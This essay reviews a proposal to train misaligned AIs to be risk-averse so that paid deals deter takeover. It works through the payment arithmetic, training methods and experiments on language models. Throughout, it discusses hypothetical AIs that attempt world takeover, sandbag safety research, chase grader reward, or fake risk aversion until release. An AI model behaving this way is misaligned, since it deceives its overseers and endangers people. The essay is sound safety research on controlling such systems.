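If developers can train a known attitude to risk into the working model, the overseer no longer has to prepare for all the others. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends this as a second line of defence in case an AI has goals that its developers did not intend. Its example target is a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar.

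This agent is only mildly cautious about small sums. If it gains $10 from a fake and the fine is $40, a 16% chance of being caught is enough to deter it, compared with 20% for a risk-neutral agent. If both amounts are 100 times larger, almost any chance of being caught deters it. Thornley and MacAskill want to deter the largest gamble, an attempt to take over the world.

They prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because its utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to justify every risk. Because wealth does not affect a CARA agent's choices, trainers can also tell which choice is correct without knowing what the agent already owns. Finally, a CARA agent that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent repetitions of it, so thinking about the long run does not make it less cautious.

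Suppose an AI thinks that a takeover has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. With utility written as 1 − e^(−0.01x), unlimited resources are worth 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. The developers offer a payment of x for cooperating, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x must exceed 100 × ln(51), or about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts would demand 98% of everything it could win by taking over.

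More generally, if the AI puts the chance of payment at P and the chance of a successful takeover at S, the smallest sufficient payment is ln(P / (P − S)) divided by the coefficient. The table rounds the amounts up.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment at a coefficient of 0.01 | Payment at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 60% | 50% | $180 | $1.80 million |
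| 90% | 50% | $82 | $820,000 |
| 90% | 89% | $450 | $4.50 million |
| 90% | 90% | None suffices | None suffices |

An AI that is at least as confident of taking over as it is of being paid will rebel no matter what it is offered. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their proposal therefore works only for AIs that see a real chance that a takeover attempt would fail.

The last column shows what happens if training produces a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than intended. Such an AI would look risk-neutral in most tests, since it would value a sure $1,000 about as much as a 50% chance of $2,001. Its cooperation would cost $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect that a very capable AI's work would easily cover this.

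Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The target agent cooperates, because it values the offer at 0.50 and the theft at 0.09. An agent with a risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.072 steals the $10. A larger offer would not change its choice, but greater trust that it will be paid would. If the AI thinks payment is at least as likely as a successful theft, cooperating is the better choice whatever its attitude to risk.

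### What to buy and how to be believed

The simplest deal is a wage that the AI receives as long as it follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. Forethought also suggests making one-off payments to AIs that reveal hidden goals, which researchers could then study, and paying AIs to do safety research. An AI that expects to rebel has a reason to do this research badly. If doing it well would cut the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, the target agent would do it for $1.99, whereas a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe.

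People can pay more for good research than for bad only if they can tell them apart. Audits help, and so does waiting to pay until they can judge the work. If payment comes after five years and the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, the $394 must rise to about $633 to be worth as much to the AI.

All this depends on the AI trusting developers, and that trust is hard to earn because developers control almost everything an AI reads and some make false offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying AIs, publishing the commitments, and reserving a communication channel in which nobody ever makes a false offer. They also recommend paying each running copy of a model separately, in case the copies don't care about one another's income.

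Outsiders could try to buy the AI's cooperation too. The target agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the whole universe from somebody else, so outsiders cannot make up for a lack of trust by offering more. But if the developers break their promises, a slightly more trustworthy outsider could outbid them with a few hundred dollars.

### Two training methods that use real money

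Thornley and MacAskill sketch two methods in which the AI receives real payments and can spend them as it likes, subject to safety checks. In the first, Resource Lottery Training, the developers offer the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, reward it for choosing as the target agent would, and then pay out the result. The target agent values this gamble at $4.88, so the developers reward the AI for taking it. The method takes time away from other training, and it works only when the developers know what odds the AI has in mind. The AI might also learn to be cautious when somebody states the odds, as in a casino, but not when it has to judge them for itself.

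Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning avoids these problems by adding payments to ordinary training. The developers set each payment so that the target agent's utility rises in proportion to the training reward. For a single task with a reward r between 0 and 1, one suitable rule is to pay

−100 × ln(1 − 0.9r) dollars,

which comes to $0 for a reward of 0, $60 for 0.5 and $230 for 1. Training treats a certain reward of 0.5 as exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 1, since both average 0.5. In dollars, a sure $60 is then as good as an even chance of $230, which averages $115. An AI that learns to pursue the dollars therefore has to become risk-averse about them.

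This does not work if the reward can take only two values. If the AI receives $230 when its program passes the tests and nothing when it fails, its attitude to risk makes no difference, just as when an overseer pays in chances of a fixed prize. Much of today's training on coding and mathematics uses pass-or-fail rewards. Thornley and MacAskill reply that most such training also includes small adjustments, such as penalties for long answers, which create more than two possible totals. Developers could also let the AI bet on its own success, or use tasks with several grades of success.

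A harder problem is that, during training, an AI that pursued the reward itself and ignored the money would behave exactly like one that pursued the money, because strategies rank in the same order by payment as by reward. Some models Højmark and colleagues tested already seem to care about what their grader rewards. Such a model could complete this training perfectly and still have no particular attitude to money afterwards.

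### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical ones

Developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether it does, using imaginary money (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question included a "cooperate" option with a higher chance of a modest gain and a "rebel" option with a lower chance of a vast one.

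| Training on small gambles | Chose "cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Steering | 39% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Worked examples of correct answers | About 70% |
| Worked examples, some with options that are exactly tied | About 70% |

The researchers found similar effects in four other models from three families. They also trained a model to grade other models' reasoning, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Recognising the right answer is easier than choosing it, but a grader this accurate could be useful in further training.

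Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues say that the rise from 2% to 70%, though large, is not enough for a reliable failsafe. An AI with ten independent opportunities to rebel, and a 70% chance of cooperating at each, would have only a 3% chance of cooperating every time. The overseer of the coding agent can't do fewer audits because of an attitude that holds 70% of the time. If the agent behaves like a risk-neutral one the rest of the time, the catch probability still has to be above 20% to deter it then.

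The questions may also be easier than they look. In one example from the same benchmark, the cooperative option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and the rebellious option has a 22% chance of the same loss. At a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, that loss outweighs everything else, so a model could answer correctly by always picking the smaller chance of a loss. A separate set of questions, in which the target agent should accept a small risk, helps detect models that have learned only this rule.

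### Writing caution into an AI's character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the attitude to the model instead of drilling it on gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of first-person statements that, for example, the model is "risk-averse, not timid" and that extra money matters less and less to it. Training then went as follows:

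1. The model wrote answers to open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance and charity. None of them offered two options with numerical odds, as the test questions did.
2. A second copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored how likely it would have been to write each word of those answers.
3. The researchers adjusted the first copy to match the second, until it behaved more as though the constitution were always in its prompt.

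All four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt. Prompting had worked poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably because those models were far smaller and the description much less detailed. After training, the two Gemma models did nearly as well without the constitution in the prompt, but the two Qwen models improved much less.

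The Qwen models did better when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by describing the odds in words or making the model act through a software tool. The best trained versions of the two models made the target agent's choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's gambles. These were the best of 12 versions, so a developer who trained only one should expect a lower rate. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well.

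The amount of training mattered most. The Gemma models barely changed until they had trained on more than about two million tokens (words or parts of words). In all four models, statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

It was harder to teach the right degree of caution than to make a model cautious at all. On gambles that the target agent should only just accept, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time and answered without calculating. It erred towards the behaviour of the agent that steals $10.

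Character training also made all four models prefer short-term rewards more strongly, which was the largest consistent side effect. Their general knowledge scores and interest in wealth hardly changed, and changes in power-seeking were small. A preference for short-term rewards could undermine the deals that risk aversion makes possible, because the AI would put little value on a deferred payment. If its discount rate were 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment due in five years would have to rise from $633 to about $3,000. Delayed penalties and bonuses would influence the coding agent less for the same reason. A developer should therefore measure a model's patience as well as its attitude to risk after this kind of training.

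### Would cautious AIs be safer?

Some safety researchers would rather have misaligned AIs that like risk. A reckless AI may try to take over while it is still likely to fail, which would alert people to the danger, whereas a cautious one may wait until it is almost sure to win. Supporters of risk aversion reply that an early attempt might succeed, and that people might dismiss a failed one as a malfunction. They would rather pay a cautious AI to reveal its goals. The critics doubt that a confession in a laboratory would persuade as many people as a failed takeover, and they worry that companies would retrain any model that accepted such a deal until it stopped accepting. Critics can hold this view and still prefer risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones overall, so the two sides disagree more about how much risk aversion helps than about whether it helps.

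The most important uncertainty is whether risk aversion would hold in a real takeover attempt. Thornley and MacAskill offer several reasons for cautious optimism. The target is a simple function that a model might learn before it can deceive its trainers, many degrees of risk aversion would be good enough, and researchers can test whether risk aversion learned with stakes below $1,000 persists at $100,000. They concede that an AI that already wanted vast resources and understood its training could fake risk aversion until its release. No test with imaginary money can rule that out, though every other method of training AIs to be safe has the same weakness.

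Caution might also make a scheming AI too wary to accept any deal, including one to reveal itself. An AI that already has something to lose may refuse even $1,000 with few conditions, though the usual reply to this worry is that such an offer should be easy to accept. If the target agent is confident of a continuing wage worth $394, its utility is already 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. It would then refuse even an unlimited payment for confessing if it saw more than a 2% chance that confessing would lose it everything. Developers who want confessions should therefore guarantee the wage whatever the AI reveals, so that confessing can only add to it.

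The last objection is that risk aversion could get in the way of good motives. An AI that works for payment does only as well as its overseers can measure, and one that cares about human welfare might become too cautious to help. Forethought gives the extreme case of a risk-averse AI that cares only about welfare and drives humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of an even worse future. Forethought replies that good motives should remain the main aim of training, with risk aversion as a backup, and that the AI should be cautious only with its own resources. Investment firms similarly pay traders who are careful with their own money to take sensible risks with the firm's. Thornley and MacAskill nevertheless advise developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, but instead to build AIs that follow instructions within fixed limits.
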